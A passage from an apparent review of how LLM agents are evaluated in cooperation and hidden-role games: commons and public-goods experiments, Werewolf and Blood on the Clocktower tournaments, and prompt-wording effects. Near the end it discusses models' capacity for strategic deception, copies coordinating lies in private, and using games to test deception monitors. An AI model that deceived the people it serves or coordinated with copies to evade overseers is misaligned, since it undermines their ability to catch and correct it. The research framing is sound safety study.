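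Xie and colleagues give each agent a behaviour score in every game. In the resource game, it averages four measures: how long the stock lasts, how rarely the agent over-harvests, how rarely it breaks agreements, and the final stock as a share of 60. The score leaves out the agent's own payoff, which leads to odd results. The table assumes that nobody breaks an agreement and that the final stock is what remains after the last harvest.

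| What all four players do | Each player earns | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Take nothing in any round | 0 | over 99 |
| Take 1 each in every round | 12 | 92 |
| Take 1 each for eleven rounds, then 10 each | 21 | 75 |

The last plan best follows the prompt's instruction to maximise one's own payoff, yet it scores worst. Xie and colleagues tested eleven models, nearly all from the second half of 2025, and a group of people for comparison. The models scored between 82 and 94 in this game, and the people scored 79. Those scores suggest that newer models can limit what they take and sustain a shared stock, which most of the GovSim models could not. The models don't necessarily play better than people, though, because some of the human players may have emptied the stock once preserving it no longer mattered.

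Now suppose that three players take 1 each and the fourth takes 10 every round. The stock goes from 40 to 31, then 22.5, 13.7 and 3.9. After four rounds, the fourth player has 40 units and each of the others has 4. The damage is hard to see at first, because a stock of 31 regrows by 4.5 units, while a stock of 40 regrows by 4. If the group restrained the fourth player after the first large harvest, all four could still take 1 each for the rest of the game.

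The three restrained players have not over-harvested or broken any agreement. But the stock collapses in round five and nothing remains at the end, so each of them scores about 60. With three partners like themselves, they would have scored 92. The 32-point difference is entirely due to another player's behaviour. Survival of the stock depends on the whole group, so averaging it with a measure of an agent's own over-harvesting makes it impossible to distinguish a greedy agent from one with greedy partners.

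### Paying to punish

The restrained players in that example had no way to punish the greedy one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave LLM agents that option, using a design from a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in its group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the group's members share it equally.

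Each agent then gets another 20 tokens. Members of one group keep them, while members of the other see what everyone in their group gave and can spend the tokens on rewards or punishments. Each reward or punishment costs 1 token; a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a punishment takes away 3. The agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so nobody can build a personal reputation.

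Punishment can deter free-riding here if enough members join in. When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent who gives nothing instead of 20 tokens saves 20 − (1.6 × 20)/7, or about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to give. If only five do, the free-rider loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and members can free-ride on it by leaving it to others.

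The table shows what happened. "Free-riding" here means giving 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average gift (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose the sanctioning group | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
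| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave the most, but GPT-4o earned the most. The cost of punishment explains this. An agent in a group where nobody gives or punishes ends each round with 40 tokens. Each token in the pot adds 0.6 to the agents' combined total. Rewards only move tokens around, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens, the one spent and the three removed. The average payoff is therefore

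40 + 0.6 × (average gift) − 4 × (average punishments per agent).

For GPT-4o, the first two terms come to 48.2, almost what its agents earned, so they hardly punished each other. For o3-mini at high effort, the same terms come to 47.5, but its agents earned only 37.0, so each must have lost about 10.6 tokens per round to punishment. They would have earned more if nobody had given or punished anything. A ranking by gifts alone would put this group well above o1-mini, whose agents gave less than half as much but earned more.

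People in the 2006 experiment gave an average of 18.3 tokens and used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence, but there is little free-riding to deter when everyone already gives. A better test would be to put a committed free-rider among generous agents and see whether they pay to punish it.

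Scoring should not penalize an agent for punishment that works. Xie and colleagues include a game in which five players vote on a minimum contribution and on the strength of punishments. Their behaviour score marks an agent down for punishing often, whether the punishment restored contributions or only wasted tokens.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation, while ordinary models are more successful. The results for o1-mini and o1-preview support this. Both gave almost nothing in more than half of their decisions, whereas the four ordinary models never free-rode.

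One o1-mini agent's records show how this can start. In round one, it joined the sanctioning group and gave 10 tokens, but the other copies punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.7. In round two, it moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing, and it was still free-riding there in round ten. Its stated rationales mentioned the earlier loss and the gains from free-riding. Because the agent could leave, the punishment drove it away instead of making it give more. The rationales are only a partial guide, though, since an o1-preview agent wrote in one round that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

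The results for o3-mini fit the conclusion less well. The researchers ran this model at three levels of reasoning effort, which makes for a cleaner comparison than testing models from different companies. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Free-riding fell from 7.2% to zero and then rose to 29.5%, but the last figure comes from a single run. At medium effort, o3-mini gave 10 tokens in most rounds, which is a mediocre contribution but not free-riding.

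The behaviour of o1-mini does not look like careful calculation either. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduced the giver's loss on each token, its average gift fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B gave about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, which suggests a fixed tendency more than a response to the payoffs. These checks used one run per setting, so the fall for o1-mini may be partly chance.

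Models without a reasoning mode can also free-ride heavily. Huang and colleagues tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o in a public goods game with ten copies of the model and no punishment. It scored 90.9 on a scale where an agent reaches 100 by contributing nothing. Each token returned 0.2 to the giver, compared with 0.23 in a full group of seven in the sanctioning game, so a giver lost nearly the same amount per token in both. Yet the model gave most of its tokens in the sanctioning game and very few in this one. The lack of a reasoning mode cannot explain the difference, but the option to punish or the wording of the prompts may.

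The newer models in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues show no such gap in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87 for behaviour without extended reasoning and 89 with it, and of the two versions of Gemini 3, Pro and Deep Think, one scored 88 and the other 87. Contributions and the absence of free-riding make up half of that score, so an agent that free-rode as often as o1-mini could not have reached 87. These agents had even been told to maximise their own payoff, whereas the prompt in the punishment experiment set no explicit goal. The evidence therefore supports the claim that two early reasoning models free-rode heavily in one game, but not that reasoning in general makes models free-ride.

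### Copies and mixed groups

Nearly all the GovSim and punishment results above come from groups of copies of one model. The copies share the same training and receive almost the same prompt, so they tend to make the same opening move. If each copy starts by taking 10 tons of fish, the fish stock survives without any negotiation, but if each takes 20, the lake is empty after a month. Curvo and colleagues found perfect equality among five copies of GPT-4o-mini because all five took the same unsustainable amount. In the volunteer's dilemma, copies that always chose alike would either all volunteer, when only one needs to, or all get nothing.

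A model that succeeds with copies of itself may therefore just have a habit that works when every player shares it. Cooperating with others also requires noticing when a partner behaves differently and responding. Curvo and colleagues tested this by placing different models in the same fishery.

| Group of five | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |
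| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 appear to do equally well when each is grouped with copies of itself. When the group includes a single GPT-4o-mini agent, one of them still lasts the year, while the other fails in under four months. The gap is wide, though the experiment had only a few runs per group.

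The first month explains much of the decline further down the table. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons before the first discussion and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10, a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent has 40 tons left, which double to 80. A group with three has only 20 left, which double to 40, so it has to cut its catch to 4 tons per agent immediately. Persuasion can rescue a group only if enough fish are left when discussion starts. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught too much and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the other agent agreed.

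These mixed groups also show why it is hard to credit a group's result to one agent. Replacing one GPT-4 Turbo agent with GPT-4o-mini, while keeping the other four agents fixed, shortens the group's survival by 8.3 months, but replacing one DeepSeek-V3 agent in the same way does not shorten it. The damage depends on how much the newcomer takes and how the other four respond, so no single number describes how much a model helps or harms a group. An evaluator would need to test each agent with several sets of partners and report the results separately.

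A partner can also be selfish on purpose. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the catches became much less equal. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large harvest in month four and cut back after the others discussed it with them. GovSim has no fines or paid punishments, so the four had to rely on talking.

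## Hidden-role games: Werewolf and Blood on the Clocktower

In the fishery, the simulation revealed every catch at the end of the month, so the group always knew who had taken too much. Werewolf has no such record, so players have to judge each other mainly by what they say, and the werewolves are lying. Most studies of these games report who won, but a win rate means little unless we know how often each side would win without skill.

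### What chance alone gives

In the seven-player Werewolf game that Xie and colleagues use, a village that picks its targets at random wins only 1 game in 12 (8.3%) if play opens with a night and nobody uses the seer's knowledge. The two werewolves win the rest without persuading anyone.

The same result can therefore be good for one side and poor for the other. A village that wins 25% of its games has won three times as often as it would by chance. Its werewolf opponents won the other 75%, which is less than they would win against a random draw. Ranking by win rate alone would still put the werewolves far ahead of the village.

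Small changes to the rules move the baseline a long way. If the same game opens with a day, the village gets an extra vote and can afford one mistake. It hits a werewolf at the first vote with probability 2/7 and then has two chances to find the other, at 1/5 and 1/3. If it misses the first time, it must hit at 2/5 and then at 1/3. The total is

2/7 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3) + 5/7 × 2/5 × 1/3 = 8/35,

or about 23%, nearly three times the figure for a game that opens with a night.

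The seer raises the baseline less than one might expect. In the version that opens with a night, if the werewolves pick their victim at random, the seer survives the first night with probability 4/5. The seer has found a werewolf with probability 1/3, and so can name one on the first day in 4 games out of 15. If the village always believes that announcement and otherwise eliminates players at random, it wins 23 games in 180, or about 1 in 8.

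Even the random draw overstates the village's chances, because in real games the werewolves vote too and rarely vote for each other. Having the same model play both sides gives a more realistic baseline. If copies of one model win 40% of games as the village and 60% as werewolves, the gap must come from the roles themselves or from the model being better at one of them. Another model's results in each role can then be compared with those figures.

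### Seven models and 210 games

The French start-up Foaster.ai ran one of the better-known Werewolf tournaments in 2025, and the news site The Decoder reported the results. Each game had six players: two werewolves, a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers. The witch has one potion that saves the night's victim and another that kills a player. Before the first night, the players elected a mayor, who broke tied votes. Each day had three rounds of discussion before the vote.

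In each game, one model played both werewolves and another played all four villagers. Each pair of the seven models played ten games, five with each model as the werewolves, for a total of 210. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3%, and GPT-oss-120B came last with 15%.

Foaster also gave each model separate Elo ratings as werewolf and as villager. The overall rating is the average of the two, so the three ratings marked "about" in the table can be calculated.

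| Model | Overall | As werewolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1176 | about 1078 | 1274 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1173 | 1107 | 1239 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1130 | 1168 | about 1092 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 980 | about 930 | 1030 |

Kimi-K2 ranks sixth overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second, but they played equally well as werewolves. The difference in their overall ranks comes entirely from how they played as villagers. Comparing models in the same role is safer than comparing one model's ratings across the two roles, because one side may be easier to win with. Five of the seven models have higher ratings as villagers, which could reflect the rules as much as the models.

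Foaster measures manipulation as the share of days on which the village voted out one of its own members while the model was playing the werewolves. These scores also need to be compared with chance, since a random vote can remove a villager too. GPT-5 scored 93% on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi-K2 from 53% to 30%, while GPT-oss-120B started at 14%.

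Voting out a player at random would produce similar rates. If the first night's victim dies, three of the five remaining players are villagers, so a random draw removes a villager 60% of the time. If the witch saves the victim, it does so 67% of the time. Gemini's 60% on the first day is no better than chance, and five of the other models did worse. The villages facing those five voted, on the whole, more accurately than a random draw. Only GPT-5 clearly steered its opponents towards the wrong players. Its 93% reflects a small advantage, since GPT-5 was the strongest villager in the tournament and never had to play against itself.

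The mayor's tie-breaking vote also helped whoever could win the election. With six players alive, two werewolves need to persuade only one villager to reach a three-three tie, which a werewolf mayor then breaks. GPT-5 regularly ran for mayor, promising orderly discussion. Campaigning this way is a real skill, but it would not have helped in the same way in a game without a mayor.

All of these models are now well behind the best ones. The tournament is still useful because it rates models separately by role, which later and larger comparisons don't always do.

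### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a more complicated relative of Werewolf. A good team faces a smaller evil team made up of a Demon and its minions. The evil players know each other from the start. Each night the Demon kills someone, and each day the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

In Blood on the Clocktower, almost every player has a special power, and the information these powers provide can be wrong. The Fortune Teller, a good role, picks two players at night and learns whether either is the Demon. But one good player always registers as the Demon to the Fortune Teller, and a poisoned player may receive false answers without knowing it. A contradiction between two players therefore doesn't prove that either lied, unlike in Werewolf, where two players who both claim to be the seer cannot both be honest.

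The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 on 386 games between current models for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. As in Foaster's tournament, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

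Improvement within one company was even faster. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Astra scored 580 points higher than GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 150 points behind Opus 4.6, but six months later its successor, Astra, was far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead comes from the good team, where its models are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence. On the evil team, where players have to lie to win, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost level. The top of this ranking therefore depends mostly on how hard a model is to fool.

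A smaller project, Clocktower Radio, shows how an overall rating can hide differences in how well a model plays on each team. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, are rated 1747 and 1743, each with a margin of error of about 100 points. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and 58% as evil. These percentages are rough because Kimi played 34 matches and MiMo 26, but MiMo seems much better at playing good than evil.

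Each Clocktower Radio match consists of two games. The project's *How It Works* explains that the second game keeps the same roles but swaps the teams, so that neither model benefits from an easier side or a lucky set of powers. This removes the advantage of a role from the overall rating. Measuring the size of that advantage would require each side's average win rate across all the models.

### Two coordinated bluffs

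Patel describes some of the individual games behind these ratings. In one, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that learns which players might be evil. A minion whose power no longer required it to be alive privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good team executed the minion. A good player whose role reveals the identity of executed players then truthfully confirmed that the minion had been evil. This supported the Demon's story, and the good team trusted the Demon for the rest of the game and lost.

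The plan required the minion to see that its death would do its team little harm, predict which good role might check the body, and work out what the other players would conclude. The Demon had to accept the suggestion and keep up the story for the rest of the game.

In the second example, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. The good team had correctly identified the Demon and was about to execute it. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would immediately lose the game for the good team. One minion could become the new Demon if the old one died. Instead of defending the Demon, this minion joined the accusers and proposed that they execute the Saint next if the game continued after the execution. The Saint agreed, and the Demon used its last words to support the plan.

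The trap works because the game normally ends when the Demon dies, so if it continues, the good team would think it had killed the wrong player. A careful player should be less certain. Suppose the good team is 90% sure that it is executing the Demon and thinks there is a 25% chance that a successor is waiting. The probability that the team executes the Demon and the game continues is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the probability that it executes the wrong player and the game continues is 0.1. If the game continues, the team should still be 0.225 / 0.325, or 69%, sure that it executed the Demon, so the continuation is poor evidence for killing someone whose death may end the game.

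Two games chosen for their brilliance can show that current models are able to make such plans, but not how often they make them or how often the plans fail. Patel also says that the matches reveal limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning, which is compatible with both examples. In each, the rules supplied most of the opportunity (an expendable minion, a successor), and the players noticed it at the right moment. Preparing such an opportunity from the first day would be a harder test of planning. Blanco notes that 538 games are now public with the players' full reasoning, so somebody could count how many early plans the players followed to the end and check whether those plans led to wins.

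### Comparing choices with those of human players

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose not to count wins, partly because winning depends on the whole team. A player can decide badly and still win with strong teammates, and a werewolf can survive by agreeing with everyone while contributing nothing. They stopped recorded human games at important moments and asked models what they would do, instead of having the models play.

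The recordings come from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show with skilled players, and include more than 100 hours and over 80 games under 15 sets of rules. Annotators marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side. For each moment, the model received the public information available at the time and had to choose among nine options. The correct option paraphrased what the human had done. The other eight were plausible mistakes, written by a language model that reasoned from slightly altered facts or from a typical human bias.

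Survival is a poor measure of how well an agent plays. In one question, a werewolf has an unusual power that will let it kill twice a night once its partners are gone. Its best move is to hint that a partner should expose itself immediately, which ends the day before the village can vote. Any score based on survival would penalize that partner for helping its side win.

Song and colleagues also tested two decisions directly. In the first, the model chose whom to vote out and scored only if its choice matched the human player's vote. In the second, it named the players it thought were on the opposing side, and the researchers checked its answers against the true roles. The table gives results for six of the fifteen models.

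| Model | Nine-option questions | Votes matching the human | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

The models rank differently across the columns. DeepSeek-R1 came second on the questions but was worse than GPT-5-nano at identifying opponents. GPT-5-mini answered fewer than half of the questions correctly but identified opponents slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the move that a skilled human made is therefore a different skill from working out who the werewolves are.

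GPT-5-nano's 31.7% is nearly three times the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine options, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. The role guesses are closer to chance than they look. With nine players left, three of them werewolves, a villager who named three of the other eight at random would be right 37.5% of the time on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on the questions also calls for some caution, because the researchers used that model to write the questions and the wrong options. Human annotators set and checked the correct answers, but a model may find it easier to reject wrong answers it wrote itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth at identifying opponents, a task for which it had written no options.

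Across all the models, choosing persuasive statements was easier than recognising deception or weighing what would have happened after a different move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 87.7% on persuasive statements, 69.5% on deception and 63.7% on alternative moves. The 87.7% probably overstates how persuasive the model would be in play, because choosing a convincing statement from a list is easier than inventing one during a live argument.

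The method treats one successful human's choices as the standard. Several moves may be good at the same moment, and a model that finds a better one than the human did gets no credit. The standard also isn't fully independent of winning, because the researchers took their reference player from the winning side, which luck may have helped. The method does give every model the same position, so differences in teammates don't affect the results. But no model faces the consequences of its choice, so the method can't test whether a lie still holds together two game days later, as a live game can.

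### What goes into one win

Song and colleagues mention a game in which a witch saved a villager during the night. The next day a werewolf claimed to have been the victim, and the witch believed it. The witch was the only player who could have known for certain that this was a lie. It may have lost track of its own action, failed to see the contradiction, misunderstood what its potion did, or given in to a confident speaker. The results would show the same loss whichever of these was the cause.

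The most direct way to measure deduction is to ask each player privately, at fixed points in the game, how likely it thinks every other player is to be a werewolf. Comparing these estimates with the true roles gives a score that doesn't depend on who wins. Votes are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A villager may vote with the majority to avoid suspicion, and a werewolf may vote against a partner who is sure to be eliminated anyway to look innocent. Vote accuracy therefore measures deduction reasonably well for villagers but hardly at all for werewolves, who already know who the werewolves are. Scoring votes by whether they match those of a skilled player in the same role, as Song and colleagues do, at least allows for deliberate misdirection.

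Foaster recorded how players intended to vote before and after each message, which shows whose messages persuaded others. A large shift in votes is evidence of manipulation only if the speaker was leading the others away from the truth, because an honest seer who reports a true result can also persuade the whole group.

To measure deception, an evaluator can track how much the villagers suspect a werewolf over time and compare that with how much they suspect an innocent player. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), which uses the board game Secret Hitler, likewise separates role-identification accuracy from a "deception retention rate".

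Survival is a weaker measure, and evaluators have to report it separately for each role. In the seven-player game, any given werewolf has a 5/6 chance of surviving a random first vote, so a survival rate of 83% at that point is no evidence of skill. Playing well can also get a villager killed early, since werewolves have good reason to kill the most perceptive villager first. In Patel's first example, the executed minion helped its team more by dying than it could have by surviving.

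Distinguishing bad reasoning from poor memory or poor knowledge of the rules requires changes to the set-up. Clocktower Radio makes each model compress the game's history into short notes, so a bad accusation may come from a missing detail rather than bad reasoning. Replaying the position with the full record would show which. The program also offers only currently legal moves, so a model can't lose by breaking the rules, though it can still misunderstand them.

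To test whether models were misreading the rules, Song and colleagues added a short reminder of them to each question. GPT-5-nano's score rose by 5.7% in relative terms, but GPT-5's rose by only 0.8%, so misread rules explain few of GPT-5's errors. They also rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries to see whether models were treating persuasive language as an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions improved by 6.7% and DeepSeek-R1's by a similar amount, so some of their errors had come from how other players spoke rather than from what those players revealed.

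The effect of teammates' skill is the hardest to remove from the results, and neither Foaster nor Patel tried to. When copies of one model fill a whole team, the result measures the team as a whole. Copies may also predict one another unusually well. An evaluator could replace one player at a time, as Curvo and colleagues did in the fishery, and measure the change in beliefs as well as in wins.

Asking models to report their beliefs can change how they play. Clocktower Radio requires players to consider several possible explanations of the evidence before they act, and this improved play significantly, even for models that already reason at length. A model that has to list its suspicions every round may likewise play better than it otherwise would. Running some games without the questions would show how large this effect is.

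### Lying when the rules allow it

A werewolf has to lie to play well. The rules give it a secret role, everyone at the table knows that some players will lie, and the prompt asks it to win. When a model lies well under these conditions, we learn that it can construct a false story, keep it consistent and adjust it under questioning. We learn much less about whether it would mislead a user who expects honesty, just as people don't judge a friend's honesty by how they bluff at poker.

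Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, give a reason for using such games anyway. They write that it is surprisingly hard to get models to deceive strategically. Most other tests either study text that the model didn't produce through its own behaviour, or force it into a persona and make it lie under pressure. In their text version of the video game Among Us, which also has secret impostors, a player can deceive in many ways and must choose among them. This makes the method and timing of the lies more informative, but not so much the decision to lie, because the impostor role is itself a kind of persona whose goal involves deception.

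Evidence about willingness to lie has to come from situations where honesty is expected. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky distinguishes deliberate false statements from mistakes, and refers to experiments in which models wrote that they intended to lie and then did. Tekofsky calls this rare. It is more common to catch a model making a false statement that clearly serves its interests without having stated an intention to lie. A Werewolf rating would not show whether such a statement was a lie or an error.

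Many safety researchers would reply that a model's ability to deceive matters whatever its current inclinations. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* calls measuring the deceptive potential of language models critical for AI safety. A malicious user can give a model a reason to deceive, and further training can alter its inclinations without changing its skills. Ability also affects supervision, because overseers have a fair chance of catching a model that can't keep its story consistent through three days of questioning. Patel's examples suggest that overseers should no longer rely on such inconsistency, particularly when several copies of a model can coordinate in private.

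The games are also useful for testing monitors. Every player's true role is recorded, so researchers know which claims about roles were false and can check whether a monitor would have caught them. This is difficult with ordinary conversations because there is no record of which statements were lies.

A low score as a werewolf is harder to interpret, because the model may be a poor liar or may be reluctant to lie even in a game. An evaluator worried about ability would need to know which. They could check the model's private reasoning for plans it formed but didn't carry out. They could also give it a false story to defend, so that it no longer has to decide whether to deceive, and see how long the story lasts.

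Skill on the good side is much less troubling. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents Werewolf as a test of the communication and negotiation that future assistants will need, and an assistant that deals with strangers on someone's behalf should be hard to fool. For that purpose, a model with MiMo's profile, strong as good and weaker as evil, might be better than one with Kimi's, even though their overall ratings are nearly the same.

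## The same game with different wording, stakes and moral setting

Most of the scores so far come from games with one set of numbers, one language and one story. Changing these can leave every player's best move the same, in which case a score that reflects how well a model handles the game should barely change. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, scores changed a great deal. Whether that is a fault depends on what the researchers altered. Multiplying every payoff by ten gives a player no new reason to act differently, but learning that the profitable move breaks a contract might give it one.

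### Multiplying every payoff

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral option names. The game's payoffs are penalties, so lower is better.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Option B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A is defection. A player who picks A instead of B gets a penalty of 6 instead of 10 if the partner picks A, and 0 instead of 2 if the partner picks B. Multiplying every penalty by a positive constant λ keeps A dominant, because A lowers the player's penalty by 4λ or 2λ, and two players who both pick B still do better than two who both pick A. The researchers set λ to 0.1, 1 and 10, wrote the prompts in English and Vietnamese, and described each agent as either cooperative or selfish. They ran 40 games per setting.

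GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no steady pattern. The paper charts these trends but doesn't estimate their size. Han and colleagues, largely the same team, later estimated it with newer models, ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and five languages. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher a model's cooperation rate was when the prompt described it as cooperative instead of selfish.

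| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of the five models, so the choice of units alone could determine whether a benchmark ranks it as the least or the most cooperative. The average across all five models changed by only 15 points, because some models cooperated more as the numbers grew and others cooperated less.

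People also respond to stakes, but usually modestly, and mainly when the money is large compared with their income. The models' behavior changed most among small penalties, such as between 0.02 and 2. Decimal formatting does not explain this, at least for Gemini. Adding a decimal place changed its cooperation by about 1 point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed it by nearly 10.

Oddly, all five models cooperated more at the smallest scales when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the models may sometimes have treated the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers were better, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but option B would become the selfish move because it would earn 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other player's choice. A model that misread the numbers this way and tried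 to be selfish would pick B, and the researchers would record cooperation.

Even the December paper makes this mistake, listing 10 as the best payoff although its results make sense only if 10 is the worst. In the later study, the Arabic and Chinese prompts call the numbers penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, so differences between languages may come from this contradiction rather than from the language. Researchers could check whether each model understands the game by asking it, before play, which of the four outcomes gives it the best payoff.

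### Three players with assigned personalities

The December study also included a public goods game in which three agents each keep or contribute 10 tokens in each of ten rounds. The pot is multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so contributing loses an agent 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 tokens per round. Keeping the tokens is dominant in all three versions, but contributions rose with the multiplier, so here the models did respond to a meaningful change in payoffs.

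The assigned personality had a much larger effect. When the prompt called the agents selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2%. With at most ten runs per condition, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence for the researchers' view that Claude keeps a cooperative tendency despite the instruction. When the prompt called the agents cooperative, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 points. GPT-4o contributed far more in English, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages.

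The researchers then used their strategy classifier to label the models' play in the prisoner's dilemma. The classifier was about 94% accurate on artificial games with occasional errors. The most common label was win-stay, lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), unconditional cooperation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and Tit for Tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). These shares overlap because a game that fits several strategies counts towards each.

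The paper also contradicts itself about these labels. Its conclusion says Llama often defects unconditionally, which the 46.5% figure does not support. Its results link Vietnamese with defection, but its appendix links Vietnamese with unconditional cooperation and English with defection. The paper therefore lacks a consistent finding for its explanations based on national cultures.

### Layout and order

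Even the layout of a prompt can change how often agents cooperate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

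Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is exactly the gain from defecting against a cooperator, so in practically every round the model must have defected with the table and cooperated with the paragraph. The layout therefore determined whether it followed the instruction in the description to maximise its payoff.

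Most changes to how a game is presented have no significant effect on how models play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in five games. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told had one in 56 of 111. But a few of the presentation changes had large effects. Listing the two options in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, from 85%.

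Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, though many researchers treat this request as a neutral technical choice. These models are far weaker than the current best ones, but the results for GPT-5.2 show that the problem isn't limited to small models. It's also hard to predict which details will matter. Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout of the game's history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points, while changing the layout of the agent's description often had a larger effect.

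### When the paying move breaks a contract

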